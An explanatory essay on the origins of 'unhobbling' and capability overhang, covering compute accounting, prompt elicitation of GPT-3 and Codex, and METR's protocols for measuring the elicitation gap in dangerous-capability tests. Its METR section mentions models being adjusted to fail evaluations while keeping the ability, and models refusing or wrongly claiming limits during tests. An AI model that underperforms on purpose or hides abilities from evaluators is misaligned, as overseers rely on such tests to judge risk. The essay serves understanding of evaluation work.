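# Unhobbling: the origins and meaning of a category of AI progress

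## What is unhobbling?

"Unhobbling" is a kind of progress in artificial intelligence that comes from letting a trained model use abilities it already has, or from giving it tools, rather than from training a better underlying model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, introduced the term in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote "what I'll call 'unhobbling'". To hobble a horse is to tie its legs together so that it cannot stray, and removing the rope lets it run without making it stronger.

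Aschenbrenner illustrated unhobbling with an example from mathematics. Someone who has to answer a hard sum immediately will probably get it wrong. With paper and ten minutes, the same person may well get it right without having learned any new mathematics. He argued that language models were until recently stuck answering immediately, and that a small change, prompting them to write out their steps (known as chain-of-thought), let them work through problems as a person does on paper.

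The comparison assumes that a model's abilities can be separated fairly cleanly from its use of them. How separable they are depends on how developers build the model.

### How developers build a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple numerical units. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths, which researchers call weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which more than 100 experts summarise the science for policymakers, divides building and running such a model into stages.

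Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train a neural network on it. The training software gives the network a stretch of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model.

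Researchers track pre-training by measuring the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. They often convert it into perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes that the measure applies to the raw pre-trained model and does not depend on later training (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). It is about the closest measure the field has of the base model alone.

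A base model is trained only to continue text. If a user types a question, the model may well produce more questions, because questions often appear in lists on the internet. It may still have the knowledge needed to answer. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner described what pre-training produces as a "raw bundle of capabilities".

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, they have the model produce outputs and then adjust the weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Post-training uses much less computation than pre-training has traditionally needed, but it takes a good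 deal of human labour. It also changes the weights, so unhobbling can involve training even though Aschenbrenner separates it from training a better base model.

Next, developers build a product around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, filters, web access and links to other applications. Such a system may include scaffolding, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and organises its steps. Scaffolding can change what the system achieves without changing the model's weights.

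The last stage is use, which engineers call inference or test time. Each request takes some computation, and a system can use more on a hard problem by generating more intermediate work before the answer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates this inference-time compute from training-time compute. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every question.

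A company can improve its AI product by pre-training a better base model, post-training the one it has, writing better software around it, or letting it run longer on each task. Aschenbrenner's term "unhobbling" covers roughly everything except better pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models, more data and more computation in initial training.

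OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still describes the field in similar terms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that most AI methods are "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Two weeks later, Kaplan wrote that reinforcement learning "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. These two words aren't enough to show that Pachocki and Kaplan disagree. But "unhobbling" is an apt name for later training if it mostly harnesses abilities gained in pre-training, and a poor one if it teaches skills that the base model lacked, since the horse has then become stronger.

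### Measuring progress in compute

Aschenbrenner's argument runs on a particular unit of account, and the word "unhobbling" makes most sense beside it. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text would need about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That happens to be the estimate which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. For GPT-2, a year older, the estimate is 4 × 10²¹, and for GPT-4, released in 2023, between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵.

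With numbers this far apart it is easier to count factors of ten. One order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, and the number of OOMs in any increase is its base-10 logarithm. A hundredfold increase is 2 OOMs; a threefold increase is about 0.5. Where factors multiply, OOMs add. On the estimates above, GPT-4 took between 2,000 and 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2, which is 3.3 to 4 OOMs. (Aschenbrenner's text gives the lower figure as 3,000, although the table beside it implies 2,000.)

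The amount of compute used in training doesn't reflect the quality of the algorithm, and researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute accounts for both by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a company trains its next model with 10 times the compute of its last one, using an algorithm that is 3 times as efficient. Effective compute has grown 10 × 3 = 30 times, or about 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 OOMs. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old algorithm and 30 times the compute.

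How fast does the efficiency part grow? Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on standard bodies of text. They started from a known formula for the loss,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

in which E is the error that no model can remove and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. They then assumed that each year of better algorithms acts as if it had enlarged N and D by a constant factor, and worked out which factors fitted the results best. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A year holds one and a half periods of 8 months, so efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year, or 0.45 OOMs. Aschenbrenner rounds this to half an OOM. The interval is wide, however: its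 two ends correspond to growth of 5.3 and 1.8 times a year.

In a newer analysis, Epoch AI estimates a rate of about sixfold a year, close to 0.8 OOMs. It uses an index of model capabilities, whereas Ho and colleagues used text prediction. Capability scores usually come from finished models, so the newer estimate can combine gains from pre-training and post-training, and the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing.

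A new algorithm also doesn't have one fixed multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute. If the old algorithm needs compute C, the new one needs C/f(C), where f can be small in a small training run and large in a big one. The "3 times as efficient" in the example above would then hold only for a training run of a stated size. Effective compute is good for rough estimates, which is how Aschenbrenner uses it.

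Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, he estimates that the base model gained about 3.5 to 4 OOMs from raw compute and 1 to 2 OOMs from better algorithms, or 4.5 to 6 OOMs together. He leaves unhobbling out of this total and treats it separately because he considers it "the hardest to quantify". Ho and colleagues also leave it out, noting that their estimate excludes techniques that improve a model after its initial training.

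*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute grew by a factor of between 10⁵ and 10⁶ from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in line with Aschenbrenner's estimate, and by closer to 10⁷ when improvements made after pre-training are included. By this estimate, those improvements were equivalent to at least a further tenfold increase in training compute. Nobody tested this equivalence by doing a training run ten times larger to see whether it would produce the same chatbot.

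### Aschenbrenner and *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner was about 22 when he published the essay. He grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at the top of his class at 19. Goldman (2025) describes his later career in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. He worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, which collapsed along with Bankman-Fried's exchange in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people.

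OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers for comment, which he called normal practice at the company. He said the real reason was a memo he had written criticising OpenAI's protection against theft of its models and methods. OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and disagreed with much of what he had claimed since. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked with him there, wrote only that he left "under disputed circumstances" (Aaronson, in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*).

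The essay appeared on 4 June 2024. It has five chapters and runs to 165 pages and about 50,000 words, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). AI researchers already used the phrase "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Aschenbrenner applied it to the few people who, in his view, understood how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, and he wanted governments and investors to join them. AGI here means AI that can do the work of human experts in every field. He based his forecast that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" on three trends: growing compute, better algorithms and unhobbling.

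He also had a financial stake in the argument. In their interview, released the same day, Patel announced that Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm backed by the founders of the payments company Stripe, among others. By October 2025, Goldman reported, its hedge fund managed more than $1.5 billion. In July 2026 the fund lost most of its value and sold its portfolio to the investment firm Citadel, then returned with a $400 million bet (Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*). Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that he was exploring ways to rebuild it. His stake is a reason to read his forecasts with some care, but the fund's gains and losses are poor evidence about how language models improve, since a trader can be right about the technology and wrong about share prices.

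Early readers disagreed about the essay. Aaronson called it one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that the essay was admirable but its ideas were not new, and that Aschenbrenner had written up well what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs."

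The word "unhobbling" dates from 2024, but the idea may be older. If so, we need to ask where it came from and who tried to measure it before it had this name. What Aschenbrenner meant by the word is also unclear at first, because he applied it to such different things as training a model on human preferences, giving it a web browser, and letting it work for an hour instead of a second.

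## Where did the idea come from that a model can do more than it shows?

Before Aschenbrenner wrote about unhobbling, people who speculated about the future of AI wrote about an "overhang", a situation in which one thing that AI progress depends on has accumulated while another is still missing. Progress seems slow until the missing piece arrives, and can then be very fast because everything else is already in place. Between 2012 and 2026, writers used the word for idle computing power, money that companies could have spent, undiscovered abilities of an existing model, and abilities that users don't use. Aschenbrenner's idea is closest to undiscovered abilities, but the older uses explain why people expected sudden jumps.

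### Idle computers and unspent money

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a "computing overhang" in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They imagined that computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence stays out of reach. When somebody writes that software, there is already enough cheap computing power to run a huge number of copies, which could soon outnumber people. The entry for the term on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, cites this chapter. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the same idea a "hardware overhang" and listed it as one reason AI might go quickly from human level to far beyond it.

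The LessWrong entry also gives a reason the overhang might come early. Estimates put the computing power needed to imitate a whole brain at least a decade away. But natural selection produced the brain's algorithms, and they are very unlikely to be the most efficient ones for AI, so a better program might need much less computing power. In this picture, hardware is going unused, but no existing program has hidden abilities, because nobody has written the important program yet.

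GPT-3 changed what people thought was missing. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Andy Jones, 2020) defined an overhang as a time when people have long been able to build transformative AI but have not done so because no one has realised it is possible. Jones worried that this was already true. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Company accounts showed that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. A model 100 times larger than GPT-3 might cost $1 billion, or 2.5% of one company's yearly spending.

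Jones then considered what else might stop such a project. Text seemed plentiful. A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. Chips were a tighter limit. The hardware for GPT-3 equalled about 1% of the quarterly data-centre sales of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, so several companies attempting a hundredfold increase at the same time could have bought up the supply.

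A reader asked in the comments on the post why Google, whose researchers had invented the type of network behind GPT-3, had not already trained a model this big. The reply was that Google's AI laboratories had the money but did not believe that simply enlarging a model would work, and that rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions".

Jones was about right on the amount of compute but expected it too soon. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 used between 27 and 130 times the training compute of GPT-3. OpenAI announced it in March 2023, more than two and a half years after Jones wrote of projects on this scale "with timelines measured in months".

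### One model, many prompts

Jones's overhang was the money available to companies that had not yet copied GPT-3. In the summer of 2020, people trying out GPT-3 thought they had found another overhang in the model itself, in the form of abilities it wasn't showing.

GPT-3 was a base model that most early users accessed over the internet and could not retrain. They could change the prompt (the text they typed in) and a few settings, such as how randomly the model chose each token. Since the weights stayed the same, if GPT-3 failed at a task with one prompt and succeeded with another, it had not permanently learned the task in between. Either the ability was already in the weights or the second prompt had supplied it.

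Arram Sabeti, one of these users, had GPT-3 write the opening of a story from four slightly different prompts, five times each, to show how much the quality varied with the wording. Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3*, concluded that a failure in testing "only proves that your prompt didn't work". The writer Gwern Branwen made the same point in a sentence that a user of the forum MetaFilter copied into the thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020) on 18 July: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling a model means having it generate text. Branwen added that nearly every time GPT-3 seemed to fail, some other combination of prompt and settings eventually worked.

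The argument rests on the fact that one successful prompt is enough to show that a model can do a task. Failed prompts don't prove that it can't, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Branwen compared this with intelligence tests. A child who dislikes the examiner can easily get a low score, but it is hard for any child to get a top score by accident.

Branwen treated some failures as informative, although anyone can dismiss a bad result by saying that the right prompt has not been found. Taken too far, that argument would mean that no test could show a model's limits. In one test, GPT-3 had to give the parity of a string of digits as 0 or 1. Branwen looked at the probability the model gave each answer, as well as its written output. The two probabilities stayed almost exactly equal however many solved examples the prompt contained. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that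 GPT-3 could not do the task in that form.

A success can also mislead, because the model may have guessed correctly or a long prompt may have contained most of the solution. The asymmetry still holds, but one lucky answer doesn't establish "presence".

In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen applied this reasoning to OpenAI's published results, writing that bad prompts had "sabotaged" GPT-3's scores on standard tests. Branwen also blamed the way GPT-3 divides text into tokens, which often merge several characters into one chunk and split long numbers at irregular places, making arithmetic harder than it needs to be. Users can rewrite a prompt but cannot change how the model tokenizes text, though they found that adding commas to long numbers helped a good deal because it moved the token boundaries.

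### Did the standard tests understate GPT-3?

OpenAI had tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Scores rose with the number of examples, and zero-shot scores were often less than half of the scores with many examples. OpenAI called its paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and the usual interpretation was that GPT-3 learned each task from the examples as it read them.

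Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued instead that GPT-3 already knew how to do many of the tasks, and that the examples mainly indicated which one the user wanted. They called this "task location". Translation is a good test case because ten French sentences with their English versions cannot teach anyone French. The model's vocabulary and grammar must come almost entirely from its training.

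They therefore tried to get good translations with no examples. Their "simple colon" prompt had the word "French", a colon and the sentence on one line, then the word "English" and a colon on the next. Their "master translator" prompt introduced the French phrase and then added that a masterful translator flawlessly translates it into English. After this introduction, a good translation is a more likely continuation than a poor one.

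The scores below are in BLEU, which measures how much a machine's translation overlaps with a human one, and higher is better. Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell took them to have 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, respectively.

| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, OpenAI's own score | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's format, OpenAI's own score | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
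| OpenAI's format, OpenAI's own score | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, Reynolds and McDonell's rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, Reynolds and McDonell's rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, Reynolds and McDonell's rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

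On Curie, the colon prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, while OpenAI's format scored 27.9 with ten. Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered its score on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that GPT-3 had treated the example as an earlier part of the same story and carried its meaning into the translation. If examples mainly taught the model the task, a prompt with one example should not score lower than the same prompt with none.

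The paper makes general claims, but its evidence covers only one language pair and two of the smaller models. On Babbage, the colon prompt without examples scored below OpenAI's format with ten. OpenAI's reported scores with 64 examples are the highest in the table, and Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that test because of limits on the service. Their reruns of the one-example prompt scored 7 to 10 points below OpenAI's figures, a gap as large as most of the effects they were studying. They suggested that OpenAI might have changed the service or used unpublished settings.

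The experiment is good evidence that OpenAI's zero-shot scores understated the model. Changing only the wording of the prompt, with no examples, raised Curie's score from 18.7 to 33.3. The experiment is much weaker evidence that GPT-3 learned nothing from examples, or that the best few-shot scores were too low.

### A definition of latent ability

By the summer of 2021 researchers at OpenAI were trying to define what users had noticed. Their model Codex was a version of GPT that they had trained further on computer code. In an appendix to the paper that introduced it, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, called a model "capable" of a task X if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform X. They gave two conditions, either of which is enough:

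- Somebody can get the model to perform X by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, by "model surgery", or by some other technique that harnesses abilities latent in the model and does not add new ones.
- There is another task Y that the model could solve only by doing X, and the model is capable of Y.

Under the second condition, for example, a model that can alphabetize a long list of names must be able to tell which of two names comes first, even if it gives a silly answer when asked directly.

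Each condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that meets neither may still have the ability. Branwen's asymmetry is therefore part of the definition. The wording leaves open the hardest question, which is how to tell drawing out an ability from adding one. It allows fine-tuning on a "much smaller quantity of data" but doesn't specify how much smaller, and it excludes techniques that add new abilities but gives no way to recognise them. The term "unhobbling" and Pachocki's "harnessing" rely on the same distinction, which still has no test after five years of use.

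Chen and colleagues wanted the definition because they suspected that Codex sometimes wrote worse code than it could. From a set of 158 short programming problems with automatic tests, they took 30 and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. They then ran Codex on all 158 problems, putting three solved examples before each one. The examples were correct in some runs and had bugs in others.

Codex wrote buggier code when given buggy examples, and an explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Even with no examples, it did significantly worse than with correct ones, which suggests it could do better than it did by default. The gap between its results with good and bad examples was wider for larger models.

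The explanation lies in pre-training, where a model learns to continue files as their authors would have. It should therefore follow careless code with more careless code, and a larger model is better at detecting that the code is careless. Chen and colleagues considered whether the bugs had hurt Codex's performance only because they were unfamiliar. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code it had trained on was full of such mistakes. If they are right, making a model larger can increase the amount of ability it does not show, at least until somebody changes what it is trying to produce.

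### From surprise to overhang

This matters mainly because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can predict a model's average loss over a wide range of text, which falls along a smooth curve as they add parameters, data and compute, but not its specific abilities. For example, three-digit sums make up a tiny part of the internet, so a model can go from getting them wrong to getting them right with hardly any effect on its average loss.

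Ganguli and colleagues thought that this combination encouraged companies to build larger models without fully knowing the consequences. The smooth curve gives a developer confidence that a larger model will be better, which makes it worth paying for, but the model's unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what will happen once the public has it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper. In *Import AI 310*, the 28 November issue of his newsletter, Clark (2022) discussed a list by the researcher Jason Wei of 137 "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. The list included arithmetic, college medicine, Swahili proverbs and unscrambling words. Clark pointed out that people knew of these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each of them, and that models presumably had others no one had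 thought to test for. He concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think", and called this a capability overhang.

Emergence and overhang are separate claims, though. Wei's list compares models of different sizes and shows that an ability can be absent from one and present in the next. An overhang is the set of abilities that people have missed in a single model. Clark inferred an overhang from emergence, reasoning that if tests keep turning up surprises, there are probably more where nobody has tested. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many there are or how much they matter. Researchers also disagree about what counts as emergence. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), the term applies in complexity science when a few higher-level variables can stand in for a system's many small mechanisms, which a sudden rise in a test score does not establish.

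Two days after Clark's newsletter, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within about a week, journalists had begun using "capability overhang" to describe how people with no technical training were discovering that it could write spreadsheet macros and essays. This stretched the term, because only some of these uses were new to everyone. Researchers already knew about the others, but the public had not had convenient access to such a model before.

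When GPT-4 came out the following March, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that it too had a capability overhang. It had improved sharply on hard tests, accepted images, and could take in much longer texts. Each change gave people many more things to try, and Clark thought that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do or how it could be misused. He expected the first applications to look "comparatively dumb" beside what people would discover over the following months and years. OpenAI itself warned in GPT-4's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent (quoted on the web page *Emergent Capabilities*).

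### Has the overhang grown since GPT-4?

If people keep discovering what a model can do, the overhang should shrink. But companies also keep releasing new models, which can increase it. In 2025, AI safety researchers argued online about which effect was larger.

One side held that the overhang was large and that people consistently underestimated it. Most of GPT-3's known abilities were discovered after its release. Companies have since put far more effort into the next model than into studying the last one, so nobody has explored any model thoroughly before its successor replaced it. In three years people would probably know much better how to use the models of 2025, even if no one could yet say how. The practical worry was that some proposed safety rules would halt development when a test finds a dangerous ability, which would be too late if tests miss much of what a model can do.

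The other side thought that the overhang had stayed level or shrunk. Developers had begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, and this had already drawn out most of what was easy to reach. One researcher proposed a way to limit the size of what remained. Take a model's performance on the kinds of task it has trained on most intensively, and assume that with more effort it could do as well on messier work. The result is a rough upper limit on the hidden ability, and it was not especially alarming. Far more computation per task might bring results forward by 6 to 12 months, but at a cost that made it impractical. (Aschenbrenner had called unused room of this kind a "test-time compute overhang" in 2024.)

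Another participant cited scores on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs. Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with little more than command-line access and 74% with more help. People who used the models every day also reported failures, such as getting lost in unfamiliar code, that looked like a lack of intelligence and that no prompt seemed likely to fix. When a clever prompt did help, a person had usually put a lot of thought into it, so some of the credit belonged to them.

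One exchange came close to a proper test of the idea. A sceptic asked for examples of useful things that existing models could do but weren't doing. Another participant asked instead whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match the current ones if someone made the greatest possible effort with them. Researchers can measure this, and the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability that more effort would reach is now called the elicitation gap.

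The evidence on programming in 2025 favored those who thought the overhang was small. But companies had put the most effort into programming, and a computer can check the answers, so the same figures are weak evidence about tasks that are hard to grade. The proposed upper limit depends on skill carrying over from easily checked tasks to hard-to-grade ones, and nobody in the debate had shown how much of it does.

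Computer security soon provided evidence to the contrary. In December 2025, Clark wrote of a "cyber-AI capability overhang" in *Import AI 438*. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI had compared ten human security professionals with six existing AI agents and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals each found between 3 and 13 valid weaknesses, while three of the existing agents found none. ARTEMIS far outperformed the existing scaffolds and matched the professionals, and some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a person.

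Clark took this as proof that current models are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear". The comparison does show that a system's results can depend heavily on the software around the model. But two of the three agents that scored zero refused the task, so their scores don't measure what they could do. The third got stuck early because its scaffold was too rigid, which fits Clark's account much better.

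He explained why scaffolds work by comparing them to the management and procedures that help a group of people work well. But a well-run team achieves more than the same people would without direction, and it is odd to say that the whole difference was latent in each of them. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the ability belongs to the model only if the scaffold harnesses it without adding to it. The ARTEMIS results cannot show whether the scaffold harnessed the model's ability or added to it.

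The need for special effort to draw out a model's abilities may be temporary. In April 2026 Clark described how Anthropic came to develop its model Mythos after noticing that its existing models could be trained to specialise in security work. Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports that Clark and his colleagues concluded that the next really big model would have such abilities "inherent to it", without anyone needing to elicit them. If that pattern is general, the abilities people can draw out of one generation of models with special effort are a fair guide to what the next will do without it.

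### From the model to its users

The December newsletter that described ARTEMIS opened with an essay on a different obstacle, which is that many people don't use abilities AI is already known to have. Clark had asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write a simulation of predators and prey, and it finished in about five minutes. A similar program had once taken him several weeks. He wrote that most people never see AI do anything like this because finding out that it can takes time, money and curiosity.

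A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report written largely for governments, made this the definition of the overhang: the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical person uses them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published the same month, compares what AI systems can do with the value that most people, businesses and countries are "actually capturing" from them. The two gaps differ slightly, because someone may use every feature of a product and get little value from it, or get great value from one simple feature.

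In the report, OpenAI measures the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that a model generates while it works on a problem. It calls this use of "thinking capabilities". Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, users at the 95th percentile used 7 times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. They used almost 3 times as many per message, so a good part of the gap comes from sending more messages. OpenAI employees used 15 times as many tokens as the median subscriber, and more than 5 times as many per message. Across more than 70 countries, users in the leading countries used 3 times as many tokens per person as users in the lowest-ranked countries.

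Other figures in the report relate more closely to unused ability. Among monthly users of the paid business version of ChatGPT, 19% had never tried its data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. In a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, those who used the advanced features reported saving more time. This correlation may not be causal, because people whose jobs suit the advanced features would both use them more and save more time.

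Token counts measure how much work the model did, which differs from how much of its ability people are missing. Someone who asks for a recipe needs few tokens and loses nothing by it. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy and concedes that even the heaviest users are not at the limit of what the model can do. It also notes that restricting the data to Plus subscribers probably distorts the comparison between countries, because where $20 is a larger share of income, the people who pay it are likely to be unusually keen. OpenAI, which sells the product and wants people to use it more, argues that its figures understate the true gap because they leave out the most advanced users. The figures might equally overstate it if many people already get what they need.

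The new definition places the limit in the user rather than the model, so the remedy changes too. Clark's overhang of 2022 consisted of abilities that nobody knew about, including the developer. Finding them required better tests, and the idea was partly a warning, because they might be dangerous. OpenAI already knows about the abilities in its overhang and advertises them. The remedies are training courses, cheaper access and new habits at work, and the harm is lost productivity.

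The two gaps can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer gives a model a tool that lets it do something it already had the knowledge for, which is the kind of change Aschenbrenner had in mind. This narrows the gap Clark described, because a hidden ability is now visible, but it widens the gap OpenAI describes, because the product can do more and hardly anyone has tried the new tool yet.

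## How is the gap between shown and reachable ability measured?

People who test AI systems for danger have the greatest need to measure a model's hidden abilities. Suppose a company will release a model only if it can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The model may fail at every attack the company's staff assign it but succeed a year later, after thousands of users have tried other prompts and somebody has written better software around it.

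Companies may put the results of such tests into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that safety cases often rely on the premise that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. This premise is only as reliable as the testers' effort to get the model to show its full ability, which researchers call elicitation. Elicitation includes trying different prompts, giving the model tools and scaffolding, and fine-tuning it. Any ability the testers still miss is the elicitation gap.

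An argument that a model lacks an ability therefore needs evidence about how testers tried to elicit it, as well as the test scores. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) outlines such an argument for cyberattacks, in which testers document what they tried and independent reviewers check the report and the transcripts. The developer can also set the danger threshold low to allow for whatever the testers missed.

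### A margin for later improvements

The phrase "elicitation gap" seems to have first appeared in print in March 2024, in a set of documents by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Testers may well have used the phrase in conversation before then.

One example protocol is for deciding whether a model could do serious harm by working on its own. Testers run the model on tasks of increasing length and combine the results into a score. They then raise the score to allow for possible later improvements and compare it with a threshold.

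The score is a length of time. METR sorts the tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to more than a week of work, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. Adding up the model's success rates on all the levels gives a number L, and the model's "horizon" in hours is

H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, a model completes 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the five easiest levels and none at the two hardest. These rates add up to 3.34, which corresponds to a horizon of about 1.7 hours. As a very cautious starting point, METR suggested that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe.

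How much to add to the score depends on who might be able to modify the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so the margin has to be larger than for a model that stays on the company's own computers. That model still needs a margin, because someone might steal the weights or employees might modify it. METR's guidelines for elicitation give another reason to test a model at its best: a developer might have adjusted it to fail the tasks in the test while leaving most of the underlying ability in place.

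Testers can't try everything, so METR (2024) proposed that they do some basic elicitation and then sort the remaining failures by how easy they look to fix. A "spurious" failure has little to do with ability. For example, the model may refuse on ethical grounds or wrongly say that it can't use the internet, or the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions. Testers should fix such failures and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to remove these failures using a separate set of practice tasks, but not correct any that turn up in the final test.

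METR also described trade-offs in which a fix that helps on one task hurts performance on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of its allowance before finishing a long task, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes on other tasks.

Spurious failures are close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind when he compared models to hobbled horses. But deciding which failures are spurious takes judgement. METR's *autonomy evals guide*, which introduces the documents, warns that testers will overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious, and may underestimate it if they treat spurious failures as real. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure behave as it expected. It called its recommendations informed guesses.

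### What METR found with GPT-4

Testers need some idea of how large elicitation gaps are to choose a sensible margin. METR published a first estimate with the protocol, and Aschenbrenner cited it three months later. The study measured how many tasks one base model, GPT-4, completed after each successive round of improvement.

METR tested three versions of GPT-4: the raw base model, the version OpenAI released in March 2023, and the June 2023 update. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model was probably built on a different base model, so any difference in its score might have come from pre-training. It also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, to compare the gains from elicitation with the improvement from one generation of models to the next.

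Each model worked as an agent, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. METR wrote four scaffolds for this:

- The basic scaffold had a short prompt and let the model run system commands and Python code.
- The chat scaffold did the same through OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- The "all tools" scaffold added file editing, web browsing, vision and tools for structured reasoning, and was more robust.
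- The last scaffold had the model propose eight actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a fine-tuned version of the same model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

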